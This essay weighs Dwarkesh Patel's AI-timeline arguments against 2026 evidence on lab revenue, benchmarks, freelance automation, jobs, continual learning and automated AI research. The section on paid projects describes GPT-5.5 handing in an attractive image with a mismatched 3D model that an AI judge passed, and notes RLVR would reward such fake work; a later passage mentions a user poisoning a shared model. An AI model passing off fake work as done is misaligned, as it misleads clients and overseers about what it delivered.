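Patel had expected models to earn "100s of billions" by 2030. That forecast looks cautious, since growth of 50% a year, far below the recent rate, would take Anthropic and OpenAI past $200 billion during 2028. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that revenue predictions for both companies have consistently been too low. But there are signs of a slowdown. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, and OpenAI's annualised revenue did not rise between the end of September and the end of November.

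This revenue growth could come from better models or from wider adoption. Tracking what customers spend on a single unchanged model could separate the two, but the labs replace their models every few months.

Revenue is also a loose measure of usefulness, because it reflects the price of the work rather than its value, and competition pushes the price down. Anthropic's filing put the effect of price cuts and discounts at about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If a model does a $1,000 job for $10, the lab earns only $10, so AI could take over most knowledge work without the labs ever earning the trillions that Patel looks for. Revenue can also overstate usefulness, because firms pay for experiments that save them nothing.

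### Moving the goalposts

Patel says it is sometimes reasonable for AI sceptics to raise the standard each time a model meets it, as they are known for doing. If someone had shown him Gemini 3, Google's leading model of late 2025, in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. Models have since acquired general understanding, the ability to learn from a few examples, and reasoning. Each had once seemed to be the last obstacle, but most jobs remain. In 2023 Amodei predicted that within three years a model could pass for a well-educated person during an hour's conversation. Patel later agreed with him that this had come true, but said he had assumed that such a model would also do much of the work in an office.

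Patel still defines AGI by an outcome, the automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs, but he has revised his list of the abilities he expects to produce it. This is ordinary learning from evidence, because he had in effect predicted that a model with Gemini 3's abilities would automate half of knowledge work, and that prediction failed.

Patel's argument is weaker when he predicts that in 2030 he'll be saying "We also need X, Y, and Z thing to get to trillions in revenue." Because he doesn't specify X, Y and Z, any shortfall in revenue will seem to confirm his view. His 95% figure also needs a tighter definition of knowledge work. When machines take over part of a job, people move to the parts that machines do badly, and those become the job. If "knowledge work" means whatever people still do for pay at the time, AI might never automate 95% of it. Patel could fix this by defining knowledge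 work as the jobs people did in 2025. His even bets on AI handling taxes by 2028 and working as a video editor by 2032 are better tests, because anyone will be able to see whether they come true.

### Test scores and paid projects

Test scores rose extremely fast in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so that it has to discover both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1%. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, the best score went from about 5% in July 2025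 to 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

The Remote Labor Index is much closer to a job. It contains 240 finished projects from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, including architectural plans, animations, product designs and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a median of 11.5 hours of human work and $200 per project, with averages of 28.9 hours and $632.60. The AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

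When the index appeared, the best agent successfully completed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Opus 4.8 was at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 was at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Later models such as GPT-6 may do better. Part of the improvement came from the set-up, since the original agents could spend $30 per project, while Fable 5 could spend $150 and had a second agent to criticise its drafts.

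Diffusion lag can't explain the failures, because each agent had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and didn't have to persuade anyone to use it. But the results only partly support Patel's diagnosis. The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or waiting months for a result, so an agent can succeed without six months of experience with a company. In the first round, agents fell short at the work itself, before company-specific knowledge mattered. The most common problems were amateurish quality, in 45.6% of failed projects, and incomplete work, in 35.7%.

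A success rate of 15.8% is less useful than it sounds because clients also pay for the failed attempts. If Fable 5 used its full budget every time, a client would spend about $950 for each acceptable result, more than the average freelancer's price, and would still have to pick it out from the failures. In practice, clients would send it only the kinds of work it does well. Early successes clustered in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

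Finding the good one is hard for software too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that didn't match it. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, which takes the same computer skills that the agents lack. RLVR would reward fake work like this, so it can't teach this kind of task well until someone builds a better checker.

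The index also counts against a popular way of forecasting automation, which is to track the longest tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person. This works reasonably well for programming, but the agents did no worse on freelance projects that took people longer. They could finish some digital art in minutes but couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

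### Employment and productivity

Upwork's records show that models can change a market even when they can't finish most of its projects. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper in which Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Education, work history and client ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would get hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. One plausible reason is that chatbots help cheap freelancers produce work closer to that of expensive ones. OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit from good news about AI, report in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* that projects involving AI have larger budgets and more hours.

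Among employees, the effect is clearest for the young. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Patel's theory would predict this. A beginner has general training but hasn't yet learned how the company works, so a model can replace a beginner more easily than a colleague with ten years there. But firms may also stop hiring beginners because they expect AI to improve, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the gap alone.

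Employers attributed more than 100,000 American job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That is less than 0.1% of American jobs. Some companies may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may not be disclosing cuts that AI caused.

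The effect on the whole economy is also small so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Spending on data centres counts towards GDP even if nobody finds the models useful. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large". Either missing abilities or diffusion lag would produce such a result. On 24 November 2026, Patel repeated his view that models are less productive at work because they lack basic learning abilities, and said it was naive to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it could automate all white-collar jobs.

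### Rewriting large programs

The strongest evidence against the thesis comes from software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into Rust in 11 days with one engineer supervising. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with a team in support. The engineer estimated that the AI bill was about $120,000 and that the rebuild would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

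Companies pay for this kind of work and save a great deal when a model does it, so such a model seems useful as well as impressive. Patel made an exception for coding in December 2025, but that exception now covers one of the largest and best-paid kinds of knowledge work.

Amodei agreed with Patel that the number of lines a model writes is a poor measure of how many engineers a company still needs. He distinguished three things: a model writing 90% of the code, a model doing 90% of an engineer's tasks, including testing and design documents, and demand for engineers falling by 90%. Patel then asked why there had been no large increase in new software if programmers were now so productive. He also cited a study in which experienced developers, working on code they knew well, felt faster with AI but were about 20% slower. Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up work at Anthropic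 by 15% to 20% overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier.

Rewriting an existing program also suits a model unusually well. The old version specifies what the new one should do, and the agent can repeatedly run both on the same input and compare the results. In one Remote Labor Index project, a client wants an engagement ring redesigned around a different stone, and can't supply a finished version to check the new ring against. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those of earlier models, but its prongs were crude and rounded, and a person had to look closely to notice.

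## Learning from deployment or automated research as the engine of progress

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel imagines AI agents that learn from their work, as a jeweller might make better prongs after a client complained about crude ones, and then share each lesson with every other copy of the model. He credits the idea to Beren Millidge. The agents would do different jobs, each with the same core reasoning ability plus the knowledge its own job needs. They would bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would absorb it in batches. Patel thinks people have paid too little attention to this kind of learning and too much to models that write the code for smarter successors or improve the hardware they run on.

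His June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site went further, arguing that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world, so it might become superintelligent quite quickly even if nobody found a better algorithm. Greenblatt replied that this depends on how much calculation the learning takes. He estimated that a human brain does perhaps 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, while labs would soon use 10²⁷ on a single training run, over 3,000 times as many. If a model could learn as well as a person from the same amount of calculation, labs would already have enough computing power for vastly superhuman AI. If each lesson takes far more calculation than that, the pooled model will improve more slowly.

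Patel thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, and he expected it to progress gradually, as in-context learning has. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, and labs are still improving that ability. He thought a lab would similarly release a partial version of continual learning, and rivals would work out the method by using the product and soon release slightly better versions. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had called solving the problem "game set match". Patel agreed only if a complete solution appeared out of nowhere. Earlier supposed advantages, such as having more chatbot users, hadn't stopped the three leading labs from overtaking each other every month or so. The comparison with GPT-3 is a good reason to expect gradual progress, but it gives little indication of how many years that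 progress will take.

### How a session could change the weights

In June 2026 Patel described a possible method on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, called on-policy self-distillation. Suppose a model has spent a week choosing podcast clips and has learned from the host's corrections that clips should start in the middle of an argument. The method would work like this:

1. The lab runs two versions of the model with the same weights. The "teacher" has the whole week's session in its context, and the "student" does not.
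2. The student attempts a similar task, such as choosing a clip from a new transcript.
3. At each word of the student's attempt, the algorithm compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to the possible next words. The student might give a 60% chance to opening with the guest's greeting, where the teacher gives 5%.
4. The algorithm adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. After enough attempts, the student chooses clips much as the teacher would, without having seen the session.

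The student learns from its own attempts, which is what "on-policy" means. Unlike RLVR, the method needs no checker, and it gives the student feedback on every word instead of a single score at the end. Patel also prefers it to training the model on a transcript of the week. People don't get better at a job by memorising everything that happened, and small, targeted changes to the weights are less likely to damage the model's existing knowledge.

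Once the student makes a mistake, the rest of its attempt follows from it, so the teacher's feedback on that part is of little use. Patel suggests having the teacher rewrite the attempt from that point on. A harder limit is that the teacher can pass on only what it learned during the session. If it never noticed why some clips bored the audience, the student won't learn that either.

A single user's sessions may also contain too little data to change the weights usefully. Patel's example of a product that does learn from its users is Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers and learns from which ones they accept. But it gets over 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective. To get more out of scarce experience, Patel proposes "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of the user's work and practises in it. EfficientZero did something similar with Atari games. After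 two hours with an unfamiliar game, it could probably beat a human novice with the same practice, because it played dozens of imagined steps for each real one. Patel calls dreaming much more speculative, since an office is far harder to simulate than an Atari game.

He nevertheless sketched how this might work by the end of 2027. An AI would work alongside someone for a week, the person would give it a thumbs up or down, and after a thumbs up the base model would absorb what it had learned. By then, he wrote, models would improve mainly through use rather than through training before release. This schedule is much faster than the December essay suggests, although an AI updated weekly would still fall short of a human colleague, who also learns during the week.

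Patel's nearest-term forecast was that in 2026 labs would probably release something they called continual learning. Even this modest forecast seems to have been slightly too optimistic. In August he was still writing about continual learning as something to come, and in late November he said that models still lacked basic learning abilities. Cursor Tab, from a company that makes a code editor, is a narrow case of continual learning.

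### Whether the leader would pull away

By August 2026 Patel thought continual learning would favor whichever lab was ahead. He argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that the best model would attract the most work and the hardest work, and would improve further by learning from it. Labs would therefore feel pressure to release models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it in June. With continual learning, such a delay would mean four months of lost experience.

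He also expected continual learning to give the labs lasting protection against competitors. A programmer can now easily start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. Once a model has spent months learning how a company works, replacing it would be like firing an experienced employee and training a new one, so the lab could charge more. Companies would try to avoid this dependence, but labs might offer discounts to those that let a model learn from their sessions, and withhold the best models from those that refuse. Continual learning would also favour big customers. By Patel's estimate, a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it handles more than 2,400 requests at once. A large company could keep its own customised copy that busy, while an individual with a personal copy might use computing power 100 times less efficiently.

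The two essays can be partly reconciled, because in December Patel was thinking about the method, which rivals can copy, and in August about the experience, which they can't get by trying out the product. But his August argument conflicts with his own account of jobs. If what matters most is specific to one company, then lessons learned there are of little use elsewhere, and pooling them gives the leading lab only a small advantage. Company-specific knowledge also makes it harder for customers to switch labs, but this helps the second- and third-placed labs keep their customers too. Patel also concedes that merging many users' copies into one model may be technically harder than updating each copy, and he worries that a malicious user could plant something harmful in the shared model.

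### Researchers that cannot learn like a child

Kokotajlo had described another route in his comment beneath the June 2025 essay. He expected AI to become a superhuman programmer first, which would speed up the search for better algorithms. AI would then take over the rest of AI research and speed up the search again. A discovery that intuitively seemed likely to come in 2032, such as flexible learning on the job, could then arrive in the same year as the superhuman programmer. In *AI 2027*, the first version of this learning is clumsy. The developers train the model further every week, and later every day, on more and more data from real work. A more elegant method follows within months.

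*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* raises two objections to the plan to have automated researchers find the algorithm behind general intelligence. Patel first compares this plan to the old joke about losing money on every sale and making it up in volume. People have looked for the algorithm for most of a century, and he found it "super implausible" that a million copies of a researcher without a child's ability to learn would find it. He also objected that the labs are spending money on teaching models to make slides, a skill that an automated researcher doesn't need.

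The second reply is weak. A lab has reasons to hedge, and it can also sell a model that makes slides and use the revenue to pay for automating research. The first is better, because research involves learning over months which ideas tend to work. But a model may be able to find an algorithm without having the ability that algorithm produces. A model that has read every paper on machine learning and can run thousands of experiments might find a better learning method by search, even if it never got much better at searching.

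### From mathematics to AI research

In November 2026 Patel moved close to Kokotajlo's view. He thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months, and that superintelligence would follow soon afterwards, plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more.

AI's progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Two years earlier he had asked Amodei why models that knew so much didn't connect ideas from different fields to make discoveries. Models had since made hundreds of such discoveries in mathematics. Toby Ord objected that there was very little evidence of models asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replied that they had solved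 a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

He then argues that this limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so they value a new concept more than a list of settled conjectures. A lab mostly wants to know whether a change to its training recipe produces a better model, and it can find out by experiment. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Other researchers had already seen that its central component, attention, could help with long texts and let more of the training run in parallel. Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If much progress comes from combining known ideas and testing them patiently, the skills models have shown in mathematics should carry over to AI research.

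Patel also points to evidence that the process has begun. The most thorough is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

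The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Lorica reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other labs' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude "leads" about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. "Leads" means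 that the model does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely alone.

The rise within six months is striking, even though the model rated its own contribution. But if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Most of the doubling that METR found must therefore come from work that people still lead with Claude's help, or from something else.

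Patel no longer holds the December premise that an AI must be able to learn as people do before it can discover how to build an AI that learns that way. He still thinks the models lack this ability, and said on 24 November that they were still worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor. But he now expects automated research to produce learning on the job, whereas in December he expected such learning to come first and explosive progress to follow. His new forecast of a superintelligence that matches the best video editors by 2030 also shortens his earlier estimate of five to ten years for learning on the job, because the AI must have learned to edit video by then.

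### Whether AI research has good enough measures

Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the hardest part, which is defining a score for a model to improve. The score has to capture the goal and be one the model can't game, and creating it takes data and carefully built environments. Patel replied that researchers already have such scores. In pretraining, they can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen. For intelligence more generally, they could count the open mathematical problems a model solves, or train it only on text from before 1700 and see how fast it works out general relativity.

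He also argued that better learning methods tend to be general. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, but it also worked for images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. As for data, he and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in the data came from filtering and synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers do that work without expertise in any other field, so an automated researcher could do it too.

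This answers Wu for pretraining, but less well for the ability Patel thinks is missing. For years, models got better at predicting unseen text but remained unable to learn a job. One of his proposed measures, how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, is much closer to that ability. But ARC-AGI-3 tests something very similar, and although its scores rose steeply in 2026, the gap Patel sees between models and people remained. An automated researcher could raise such a score substantially without producing a model that can do his editor's job.

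### Whether faster research leads to general ability

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI research is speeding up but questions what follows from that. People with long timelines mostly doubt that an automated AI researcher would soon produce an AI that beats experts in every field, because collecting data in those fields may take time. METR measured progress towards the automated researcher, and its findings are no evidence about how soon such an AI would follow, so they shouldn't change the mind of anyone with this doubt. Tadepalli finds such a data bottleneck plausible but is undecided.

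Patel's answer to this kind of doubt is that GPT-6 is narrow too, yet it does almost everything far better than GPT-3. He expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as separates those two models, and to produce AI that is generally capable in the way people are. But the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 didn't produce a video editor, so it isn't clear why the same amount again would. That progress also depended on growing computing power and on large sums paid to human experts, which faster research doesn't automatically supply. A learning method that needs far less data would rescue the argument. Researchers can look for one inside a data centre, by giving a model a little data about something new and testing what it has learned. If automated researchers found such a method, the shortage of data in other fields would matter much less.

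Tadepalli also doubts that AI assistance explains most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in the power used for experiments, which a lab would naturally increase if its researchers became more productive. In Greenblatt's model, if computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported speeding up their own work by as much as 12 times. Tadepalli calculates that even a speed-up of 7 times would make it sensible for Anthropic to fire 98% of its researchers rather than give up its best models. When OpenAI's researchers were asked what they would trade for the latest AI, their answers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

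He adds that Google DeepMind seemed to have fallen behind and then caught up with Gemini 4, though its reported research automation looked closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. Catching up should have been difficult if automated research already gave a lab a decisive lead. Patel's December essay would also predict this recovery, since he expected competition to stay fierce.

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees that models will be superhuman at the engineering side of AI research within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the resulting models very different in nature. Good ideas would then become scarcer than the skill to carry them out. Patel's transformer example suggests that an AI could find many of these ideas by combining existing ones, but one example chosen in hindsight can't show how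 often that works.

Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, quantified the disagreement when Patel interviewed them together in late November. Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that, within three years, AI would improve itself through many rounds of research on a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data, making perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, and expected problems such as the models' need for so much data to "melt away" soon after. Both thought even the lower odds were high enough that the world needed a plan.
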